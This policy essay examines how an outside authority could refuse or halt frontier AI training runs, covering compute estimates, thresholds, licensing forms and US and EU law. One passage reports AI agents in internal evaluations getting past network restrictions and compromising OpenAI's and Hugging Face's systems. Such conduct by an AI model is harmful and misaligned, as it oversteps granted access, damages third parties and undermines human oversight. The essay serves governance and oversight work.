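# Designing an outside authority that can stop AI training runs

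## How a frontier model is trained and where an outsider could stop it

A gate on AI training is a rule that a company may not start, continue or build on a training run without permission from an outside body, the gating authority. A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model. Proposals for gates mostly concern frontier models, the most capable models of their day. A handful of companies (the "labs"), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have the money and chips to build them. The gating authority would have to decide whether a run may go ahead and enforce any refusal.

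In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and find that no structure connects the three. Labs build models and make the decisions about them. Independent evaluators can inspect the models and give warnings, but they conclude that at most labs an outsider who disagrees with a decision cannot block it. Where an outside authority could step in depends on how a lab makes a model, because some stages are visible from a satellite and others leave almost no trace outside the building.

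### From chips to release

A lab first needs chips. Computing capacity is usually measured in "H100-equivalents", each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), while Google DeepMind uses its parent company's chips. An outsider can see much of this activity, since chips leave sales records and rental contracts, and the buildings are enormous. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle and more land than 450 soccer fields, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A government could block a sale or a lease, but this would block computing capacity in general, including capacity the lab might have wanted for serving customers. At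 this stage, the lab itself has only a rough idea of the model it will train. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, places this planning three to twelve months before training begins.

The lab next runs experiments, training small models to learn which designs and data work and extrapolating from the results to the large model. Each experiment is small, but together they can use a lot of computing. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Someone with access to a cluster's records would see many modest jobs but learn little about what the lab had found out. To stop this stage, an authority would have to stop most of the lab's ordinary research.

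Pretraining is the largest computation in training. The model processes trillions of tokens (fragments of text or other data) and adjusts its parameters to predict what comes next. Anyone with a copy of the learned parameters, called weights, and enough chips can run the model. In the last days or weeks before pretraining starts, the lab fixes the configuration and commits the chips. Erben and colleagues favour notifying a regulator at this point, because the lab's estimates are good by then and it has not yet spent the money. This is also the natural time for an authority to refuse a run. An authority could interrupt a run later too, because labs save checkpoints (copies of the weights partway through) from which training can resume. But waiting has a drawback, because every checkpoint is already a model with some ability.

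Post-training makes the pretrained model useful through fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that succeeded. The amount of computation varies widely. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, devoted roughly 20% of the computing for its R1 model to post-training. Erben and colleagues analyze one preference-tuning step that took about 1/80,000 of the computation originally used to train a 405-billion-parameter model, yet raised its aggregate test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Monitoring power lines would not reveal a step that small, so an authority could prevent it only with people inside the lab or some control over the weights.

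The lab then tests the model and often uses it inside the company, which is called internal deployment. Outsiders see these stages only if the lab lets them, though the model may cause harm before it is released. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of both OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a separate company. No human directed the individual steps. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

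The last stage is release, which everybody can see. The lab either offers the model as a paid service on servers it controls or publishes the weights for anyone to download. An authority can forbid a release or order a hosted service to close, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Measuring the size of a run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. Each operation is one FLOP, and FLOP/s measures how many a chip performs per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s its speed. Many published figures count only the final pretraining run. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines on the EU's AI Act, also counts fine-tuning and the generation of non-public synthetic training data, including samples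 the lab discarded, but excludes safety testing and exploratory research.

There are two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the forward pass through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about four, for a total of six. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count. Training a model with two trillion active parameters on 83 trillion tokens would take about 10^27 FLOP.

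The other starts from the hardware:

C = chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that training achieves. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60%. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another.

A hypothetical lab applies for permission to train a model with 10^27 FLOP over 90 days. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 40% utilisation, one chip running for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) contributes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP, so the lab would need about 320,000 H100-equivalents. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 32,000, and one of 10^25 about 3,200.

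The example is close to the present frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, cites New York Times figures that put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 operations. Epoch AI's median estimates are that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five labs it covered, had 615,000. The applicant's run would use less than a fifth of OpenAI's capacity at that time, or about half of SpaceXAI's. The largest single site had about 300,000 H100-equivalents by mid-2025, nearly enough for the run, and Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At OpenAI's ratio of power to chips, the run would draw roughly 350 megawatts.

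The figure of 320,000 chips, however, depends on the run's length and numerical precision. Over 180 days, the lab would need half as many chips. Training at 8-bit precision roughly doubles a chip's speed and would halve the number again, to 80,000. The Commission's method counts every operation the same whatever its precision, so the run's measured size would not change. An authority that looked only for clusters of 300,000 chips could therefore miss a run of the size it cared about.

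The two formulas also draw on different evidence, so each can be used to check the other. Labs guard their model designs and dataset sizes, but chip counts and running times are less sensitive, and a cloud company can confirm them. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s, the first formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the second formula implies that this much computation would take about 67 days, which is plausible. Erben and colleagues report that the methods can differ by up to a factor of two, and the European Commission accepts a 30% margin of error in what companies declare. Estimates this accurate can distinguish a 10^26 FLOP run from a 10^27 FLOP run, but they will not settle a dispute over a run just under a legal limit.

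### Permission compared with notice, release approval and liability

Most existing and proposed rules for frontier models let a lab train without outside approval. A disclosure rule requires the lab to report what it is doing but leaves the lab to decide whether to train. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross a compute threshold, but it may keep training while officials read the notice. The Commission can later demand safety measures, impose fines or recall a model from the market.

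If a lab needs an outsider's approval to release a model, the outsider can veto the release, but by then the model already exists and the lab may be using it internally. The US federal restrictions of 2026 applied to releases. Liability applies even later, when a court orders the lab to pay for harm. The threat of liability may make a lab more careful, but it doesn't require the lab to ask anyone's permission, and it deters less when the damage would exceed what the lab could pay.

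These rules can support a gate and may well lead to one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a path in which labs first notify the government of planned runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually need advance approval, as they would for a rocket launch or certain high-risk biological experiments. Only that last step is a gate on training. Belfield treats approval of releases as a separate measure, and the OpenAI incident shows why an authority might want both.

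### Why training is the easier place to stop

The main argument for acting this early is that training a model takes far more chips than running it. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and then run on a cluster of only a few. The ratio would be even larger for the applicant's model. To prevent training, an authority has to watch a modest number of very large sites, but to prevent the use of a model that already exists, it has to worry about every small cluster that could hold a copy.

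A trained model is easy to copy. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. He also notes that training spreads copies across many chips and saves checkpoints. A lab that agreed to delete a dangerous model would therefore have great trouble proving that it had done so. Barnett concludes that a workable regime most likely has to prevent such models from being trained.

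Somewhat more can be done about use than this suggests. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates access control on hosted models as deployable now, and Google's cloud platform already restricts some advanced models to approved customers. Serving the public also takes many chips. OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and running its products. An authority could therefore detect and shut down a mass-market service. It could not easily catch a small group running a stolen copy, or a lab quietly using its own model to do AI research, and Barnett worries most about these uses.

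Training is also easier to police than use because big runs need big sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) accepts that frontier-scale data centres are too large and power-hungry to hide, but warns that newer methods make it more feasible to spread a run over scattered hardware. If those methods reach the frontier, training will start to become hard to police for the same reason that use is.

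### The case against refusing a run

An authority that decides before pretraining has no model to examine. Belfield, who favours early oversight, concedes that people often learn what a system can do only after training, or even after deployment. More compute predictably lowers a model's error in guessing the next token, but particular abilities are harder to forecast. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites OpenAI's GPT-3 to show how abilities can appear without warning. Early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that a finer measure would show steady improvement. They may be right, but an authority would still have to know which finer measure tracks a skill such as designing a pathogen, and what score should cause concern.

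A gating authority will sometimes refuse a harmless model and sometimes approve a dangerous one. Refusing a harmless model also hurts people if that model would have sped up drug discovery or raised living standards. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that if one lab stops while its rivals continue, it may lose years of work without making the world safer.

Two facts reduce the losses from a refusal but do not eliminate them. A refusal need not apply to models already in service, so the applicant could use its 320,000 chips to run those. The authority can also reverse a refusal a month later, whereas it cannot reliably eliminate a set of weights once they exist. This difference favours caution when the possible harm is very large and the delay is short, but it is a poor justification for renewing a refusal indefinitely because no evidence would ever satisfy the authority. It would help to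 grant permission in stages, letting the applicant train up to 10^26 FLOP and examining the checkpoint before deciding about the rest, although this would allow a more capable model to exist than before.

A gate must meet four requirements to be worth these drawbacks. It must cover the right runs, so that the lab cannot produce the same model by a route that needs no permission. The authority must be able to monitor those runs, which means knowing where the chips are and what they are computing. It must also judge the runs, though most of the evidence will come from the lab, which understands it better than anyone else. Finally, it must be able to stop them, even when the lab already has a partly trained model and another country offers to host the rest of the run.

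## Choosing which training runs need permission

A permission system needs a trigger, a fact about a planned run that requires the lab to apply. Ideally, the trigger would identify every run that could produce a dangerous model, and the authority could verify it before the lab had spent much money. These aims conflict because an outsider can count chips, operations and dollars in advance but cannot test the model until it is trained.

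### What an authority can measure in advance

The most common criterion is total training compute, which the lab can calculate in advance and the authority can check against the hardware. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that a high threshold exempts universities and small companies, because they cannot afford runs of that size. A lab would find it hard to dispute the arithmetic for a single planned run, but could much more easily dispute what counts toward the total, for example by calling part of the work research.

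Cluster speed, measured in FLOP/s, depends on the hardware, so the authority can establish it before anyone proposes a run. The applicant's 320,000 H100-equivalents have a theoretical speed of about 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. A speed limit also restricts how soon a lab can reach a given total amount of computation. At 40% utilisation, a cluster rated at 10^19 FLOP/s would need about eight years to complete the applicant's run. However, the lab could dispute which numerical precision sets the rating, or whether two linked buildings form one cluster, and training spread over many small clusters might escape the trigger. A speed trigger also covers clusters that only run finished models for customers. It is therefore better suited to deciding which hardware must be registered than which runs need permission.

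Revenue is the easiest trigger to check because it appears in audited accounts. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, reserves its heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. But a new lab with rich investors could train a dangerous model before it had any revenue. Spending on the run is a more relevant trigger. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the applicant's 691 million chip-hours would cost about $1.4 billion. However, a lab that uses its parent company's chips could dispute the price. A spending threshold would also need regular adjustment, because a dollar buys more computation every year.

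A capability trigger targets the danger directly, but before the run the authority can test only the lab's previous model or an early checkpoint and extrapolate. The lab could dispute the choice of tasks, the score that should cause concern and the extrapolation, even if everyone trusted the test results. The tests also go out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the skills relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

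The last candidate trigger is a lab's use of one model to build the next. Barnett worries that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference, without any large training run, and that it would look less dangerous than a model with obviously harmful skills. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. The authority could check for such use in the lab's records of which models its staff run and for what purpose. But an engineer who asks a chatbot to fix a bug in training code is using a model to build its successor, so the trigger would have to specify how much help requires permission. The lab could then dispute how fast its research would have gone without the model, which nobody can observe directly.

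### Thresholds in law and in proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international control of AI. Four of them specify thresholds: the proposals by Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. The table lists their numbers alongside the two best-known legal thresholds. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes California's law, like those of New York and Illinois, as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

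| Law or proposal | Threshold | Duty above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks; no permission needed to train |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish safety information and report incidents; no permission needed to train |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP, or a cluster of 16 H100s | Accept monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 in post-training | Do not train |
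| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Do not train |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^17 FLOP/s | Obtain a licence |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP, or 10^19 FLOP/s | Do not train or build |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP/s | Obtain a licence |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP, or 10^20 FLOP/s | Do not train or build |

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", but the lab may try to rebut this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence.

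The prohibitions differ by a factor of a thousand because the proposals have different aims. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress at the frontier, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used nearly forty times the compute their limit would allow. They set their monitoring thresholds at 16 H100s and 10^22 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days but would need about five years to reach the prohibited 10^24, so a cluster too small to monitor poses little risk of a prohibited run. Miotti and colleagues, like Aguirre, would instead let labs train between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP if they hold a licence. An authority would act as a gate, judging individual runs, only in this band.

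The applicant's run would be illegal under the two stricter proposals. The other two prohibit runs at 10^27 FLOP, which is exactly the size of this run, so whether it exceeds the threshold depends on what computation the authority counts. The applicant's cluster, however, is more than three times as fast as Aguirre's speed limit allows and 32 times as fast as Miotti's allows.

### What counts towards the total

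There is no standard definition of training compute, so the applicant's total depends on the counting rule. Suppose the applicant's 10^27 FLOP covers only the final pretraining run, and the lab also does three other things.

It post-trains the model, which adds 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP if post-training takes a fifth of the combined total, as it did for DeepSeek's R1. The share could be far higher. One contributor to the forum discussion *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that the compute for reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining for xAI's Grok 4 and possibly for OpenAI's GPT-5. If the two were equal, post-training would add another 10^27 FLOP.

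The lab also generates synthetic training data with an older model. If that model has 500 billion active parameters and writes 100 trillion tokens, generating the data takes 10^26 FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. If the lab keeps only a fifth of the text, it might argue for counting 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but the European Commission's method includes the compute used for the discarded samples.

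Finally, the lab had already tried the pretraining run once and abandoned it after 3 × 10^26 FLOP because of a fault in the data.

| What the authority counts | Applicant's total |
|---|---|
| Final pretraining run only | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| The same, plus post-training at DeepSeek's share | 1.25 × 10^27 |
| The same, plus all synthetic data | 1.35 × 10^27 |
| The same, plus the abandoned attempt | 1.65 × 10^27 |
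| All of these, with post-training as large as pretraining | 2.4 × 10^27 |

A ban on runs above 10^27 FLOP would therefore allow the applicant's run under the narrowest rule and forbid it under all the others. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, the applicant's run would exceed it under every rule, but the choice of rule would determine whether a run whose pretraining stopped at 9 × 10^24 FLOP also exceeded it.

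If the applicant started from an existing checkpoint that had taken 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the new run would need to add only 6 × 10^26 to reach 10^27. A rule that counted each run separately would let a lab reach any total through a series of small runs. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov infers from published loss curves that both OpenAI and Anthropic are probably extending the pretraining of existing models. The authority should therefore count all the compute used since the model's training first began. It should also add together the compute of merged runs. If a lab trains two copies separately for 5 × 10^26 FLOP each and combines their weights, the merged model has used 10^27.

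Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", is harder to count. Suppose the applicant trains its large model and then distils much of its ability into a student using 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting only the compute used to train the student and generate its data would probably leave it below California's threshold. Adding the teacher's training compute would put it above 10^27 FLOP, but the same rule would also cover a tiny model that had learned from a few thousand chatbot answers. A developer distilling another lab's model might not know the teacher's total, since labs usually keep it secret. For distilled models, a capability test would work better than counting compute.

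Fine-tuning raises a similar question about when a modified model becomes a new one. Under California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed, a model fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have counted as a "derivative" of the original. Miotti and colleagues would instead require a licence for any modification that increases capability, whatever its size. This would cover post-training steps that use too little compute to reach a threshold, but the lab would have to test the modified model to know whether it had needed permission.

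The simplest defensible rule is to count every operation that shaped the model's weights or produced its non-public training data, from the start of the model's history. An abandoned run should count towards a later model only if that model reuses the run's weights or data. An abandoned run that crossed the threshold would still need its own permission, because it leaves a checkpoint that somebody could use.

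Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing in chip-hours, with the purpose of each job, and limit the share that goes to improving capabilities. In their illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%. This method avoids having to decide where one run ends and another begins, and it would cover failed runs and experiments as well as finished models. It would require judgments about what counts as capabilities research, and Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic version. They think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%. Such a log could support a permission requirement, but the authority could not tell from it which run to examine.

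### How a fixed number ages

Algorithmic progress lets labs reach the same capability with less compute. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, a model that takes C FLOP today will take

C / r^t

after t years. Barnett cites estimates of r from 3 to 60. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years at the low rate and about 3 × 10^22 at the high one. For a 90-day run, the number of H100s needed would fall from about 32,000 to 3,600 at the low rate, or to nine at the high one. An older estimate in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, comes to about 2.5 times a year.

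The high rate is doubtful across such a large difference in compute. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs more than small ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a new design cuts the compute needed by a factor of four at 10^25 FLOP but by a factor of only 1.1 at 10^20. A lab that became 60 times more efficient at the frontier would therefore not necessarily achieve the same saving on nine chips. But even the low rate would make a fixed threshold obsolete within a few years.

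California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP already seems too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some considerably less, according to IT之家's news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He credited better algorithms for much of recent progress and said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than those of most competitors.

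Nesov points out that "most" in the statement leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to exceed 10^26. Nesov guesses that one of them took 3 × 10^26 and that new methods have since cut the requirement by a factor of three. If so, matching that model today would still take 10^26. That is reassuring about small hidden projects for now, but it also means a single year's progress can use up most of the margin in a threshold.

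New data from OpenAI suggest that the pace may be increasing. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before post-training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The data covered 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity, the form of loss that OpenAI reported, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After the trend changed in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

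METR's chart plots loss against release dates rather than compute, and OpenAI may also have used more chips, so the chart does not directly measure algorithmic progress. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it fixed the problem, a single model benefited from two years of research. If gw is right, the authority should not expect the steep rate of improvement to last. But a threshold reviewed once a year would have been out of date either way, because the improvement came within months.

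### Does pretraining compute still matter?

Critics of compute thresholds argue that labs now improve their models mainly by other means. OpenAI's data give them some support. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) concludes from the data that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the time labs adopted heavier reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. One of its four measures, from a test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

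The criticism loses some force because reinforcement learning is also training, so a total that includes it will rise as labs spend more on it. Pretraining has also started to improve again. thezvi dates the change to GPT-5.3, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, cites the same OpenAI data as evidence that pretraining has not hit a limit.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate progress due to better pretraining from other progress. The study took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's score on a broad capability index from its pretraining loss and release date. At the same pretraining loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. So about half of the progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) would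 have continued without any improvement in pretraining. Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to the leading closed models. Even so, it suggests that pretraining still matters and that a permission requirement covering only pretraining would miss much of the progress.

Inference scaling is a more serious problem for compute thresholds. A lab can often get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer, which adds nothing to the training total. Barnett accepts that this might make a permitted model dangerous, though if it took a great deal of computing, only large clusters could supply it, and the authority may already be watching those. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that labs probably don't owe most of their recent gains to ever-larger spending on each task. The practical answer for a gate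 is to test a model with as much inference as a well-funded user could afford.

Some people at the labs would use pretraining loss as the trigger. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes it as a metric for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants labs to agree on limits they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Loss has one clear advantage over compute because it usually reflects improvements in algorithms that produce a stronger pretrained model from the same number of operations. A lab can forecast the loss before a run but cannot measure it until the model is at least partly trained.

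Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability scale. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a loss limit could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Labs could also train in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. And a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models behave in unintended ways.

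Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, illustrate the second problem with a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its measured perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot such a crude trick, but they might struggle with a lab that changed how it divides text into tokens for a plausible technical reason. Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit as one part of a wider system. They also warn that labs would keep discovering better methods while the limit held, and could use them all at once if it were lifted. A compute limit has the same weakness.

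So compute is a poor measure of danger, and loss is only a partial replacement. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats a compute threshold as a filter for choosing which runs to examine more closely. This is a much easier use of compute, because a filter can flag many harmless runs as long as it rarely misses a dangerous one. The authority would still need further evidence to justify refusing a run.

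### A rule the authority could use

A workable rule would start with a compute filter that requires a lab to apply before it takes any model past 10^25 FLOP, counting the model's whole history, including post-training and synthetic data. This number comes from a rough calculation. Suppose the authority believes that a model worth refusing would take at least 10^26 FLOP today, and that it will revise the filter in six months. By then, algorithmic progress would cut the requirement to 5.8 × 10^25 at Barnett's low rate and 1.3 × 10^25 at the high one, so a filter of 10^25 would still catch such a model. After a year at the high rate, the filter would miss it, because the model would take only 1.7 × 10^24. The starting figure of 10^26 is an assumption, and the authority would lower the filter in proportion if evidence showed that smaller models are dangerous.

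A lower threshold covers more companies. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that 10^25 FLOPs is about one-hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models and that this threshold would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In an earlier post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that a draft bill with this threshold would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His objection is strong if every application leads to a long review, but much weaker if most applicants can submit a short form and begin training within days.

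To decide whether a lab can use the short form, the authority would test the lab's strongest existing model, with ample inference compute, for a few specific dangers, such as the ability to help with biological weapons. If the model fell well short of these capabilities and the planned run was not a large step up from it, the lab could proceed after notifying the authority. Otherwise, it would need a full review, with further tests at agreed checkpoints. Kaplan would also track how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up the lab's research, and the test should include both. If the lab's records show that its models already do much of the work of developing their successors, the authority should require a full review regardless of the planned run's size.

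The test must also cover models below the filter, or distilled and unusually efficient models would escape review. If a lab finds that any of its models matches one that needed a full review, it should have to report the model and stop further training until the authority responds. This rule is weaker than advance permission because the model already exists. It also depends on the lab to test its smaller models honestly.

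Finally, the filter needs an expiry date. Every six months, the authority would publish the lowest compute total at which it has seen a model of concern, its estimate of algorithmic progress, and a new filter based on both. If it missed the date, the threshold would fall automatically at the highest credible rate of algorithmic progress. This would give the labs a reason to supply the data on time. The authority could raise the threshold again if the models near it proved harmless.

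Such revisions cannot go on forever. Koopmanschap and Barten find that hidden clusters become much harder to detect below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size can perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, three times the proposed filter. Barnett concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research into better algorithms as well. Without those restrictions, the authority would have to find smaller clusters after each revision.

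## Giving an authority the legal power to refuse

A compute filter determines when a lab must contact the authority. The authority's power to then keep the run from starting depends on the law behind the filter. That law must specify who has to act, what happens if the authority does nothing, and who has to prove their case.

### Legal forms, from notice to licence

The table runs roughly from the weakest form to the strongest.

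| Form | Who must act | If the authority is silent | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | The lab informs the authority | The run goes ahead | Nobody, since there is no decision to contest |
| Notification with a waiting period | The lab informs the authority and waits | The run may start when the period ends | The authority, which must persuade a court to stop the run |
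| Power to object | The lab informs the authority, which may forbid the run itself | The run may start when the period for objecting ends | The authority, which must justify its order |
| Licence for each run | The lab applies | The run may not start | The lab |
| Standing licence for the developer | The lab applies once, then renews | A licensed lab may start any run its licence covers | The lab to get the licence, the authority to withdraw it |
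| Licence for the data centre | The owner of the chips applies | An unlicensed site may not host large runs | The owner |

US law uses several of these forms in other industries. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and officials who want to block the merger must ask a court. A company that wants to test a new drug on people may start 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives its application, unless the agency orders a hold, which it can do without a court. To sell the drug, the company must show that the drug is safe and effective and get the FDA's approval, so the drug stays off the market if the agency never answers.

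Whether a run may start when the authority hasn't answered matters because a new authority will probably have too few experts. An overworked authority that can only object would let dangerous runs through by missing its deadlines, and a lab could make this more likely by filing thousands of pages. An overworked licensing body would delay harmless runs. A lab could challenge such a delay in court, because the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs US federal agencies, lets judges compel a decision that an agency has unreasonably delayed. No comparable remedy exists for a dangerous run that started because the authority hadn't reviewed the filing in time.

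A standing licence may not be stronger than a licence for each run. A standing licence, like an airline's operating certificate, lets the authority check the company's security, staff and records, and losing it would put all the company's work at risk. But a company in good standing could start an unusually dangerous run without a new decision from the authority. Renewal is also a weak check, because a US company that applies on time generally keeps its old licence until the agency decides.

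If the applicant rents its 320,000 H100-equivalents from a cloud provider, a data-centre licence means that both companies would have to break the law to carry out an illegal run. The licence adds little protection when the lab and the data centre have the same owner, as is the case for Google DeepMind.

### What existing laws allow

The three main US state laws on frontier AI don't give anyone the power to stop a training run. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.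 An auditor might find that a lab had ignored its own safety framework, but could not order it to stop training. A developer could comply with all three laws and start a run without anyone's approval.

The EU AI Act gives officials more power, though mostly over models that have reached the market. Article 93 lets the Commission demand safety measures, but it is unclear whether these could include halting a training run. Article 55 requires companies to address risks from a model's development as well as its use, which suggests that the Commission could demand that a company suspend a run to reduce risk. But Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A lab ordered to stop training would cite that exclusion, and no court has ruled on the question. Even if the Commission does have this power, a run could continue unless the Commission acted to stop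 it.

At the federal level in the United States, Congress has passed no law requiring permission to train.

### The bills before Congress

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, contains the most detailed power to stop training. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page shows the bill still in committee, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a lab's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, where "imminent" means present or impending. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed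 dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

The Secretary could start with a provisional order lasting at most 45 days, issued without warning the lab if the danger left no time for a warning. The lab would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. If the lab requested a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30 days, only five days would remain to issue a final order. If the Secretary missed that deadline, the lab could resume training, and the Secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts.

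This power suits a run that has already produced something alarming. The Secretary would struggle to use it against the applicant before training, because it is hard to show that a model that does not yet exist presents an impending catastrophe. The bill also defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The applicant would reach that total after nine days of its 90-day run, and could argue that any earlier order was unlawful. The sponsors probably meant to cover unfinished models, since they define a frontier developer to include a company that has only begun training one. Clearer wording would avoid the dispute.

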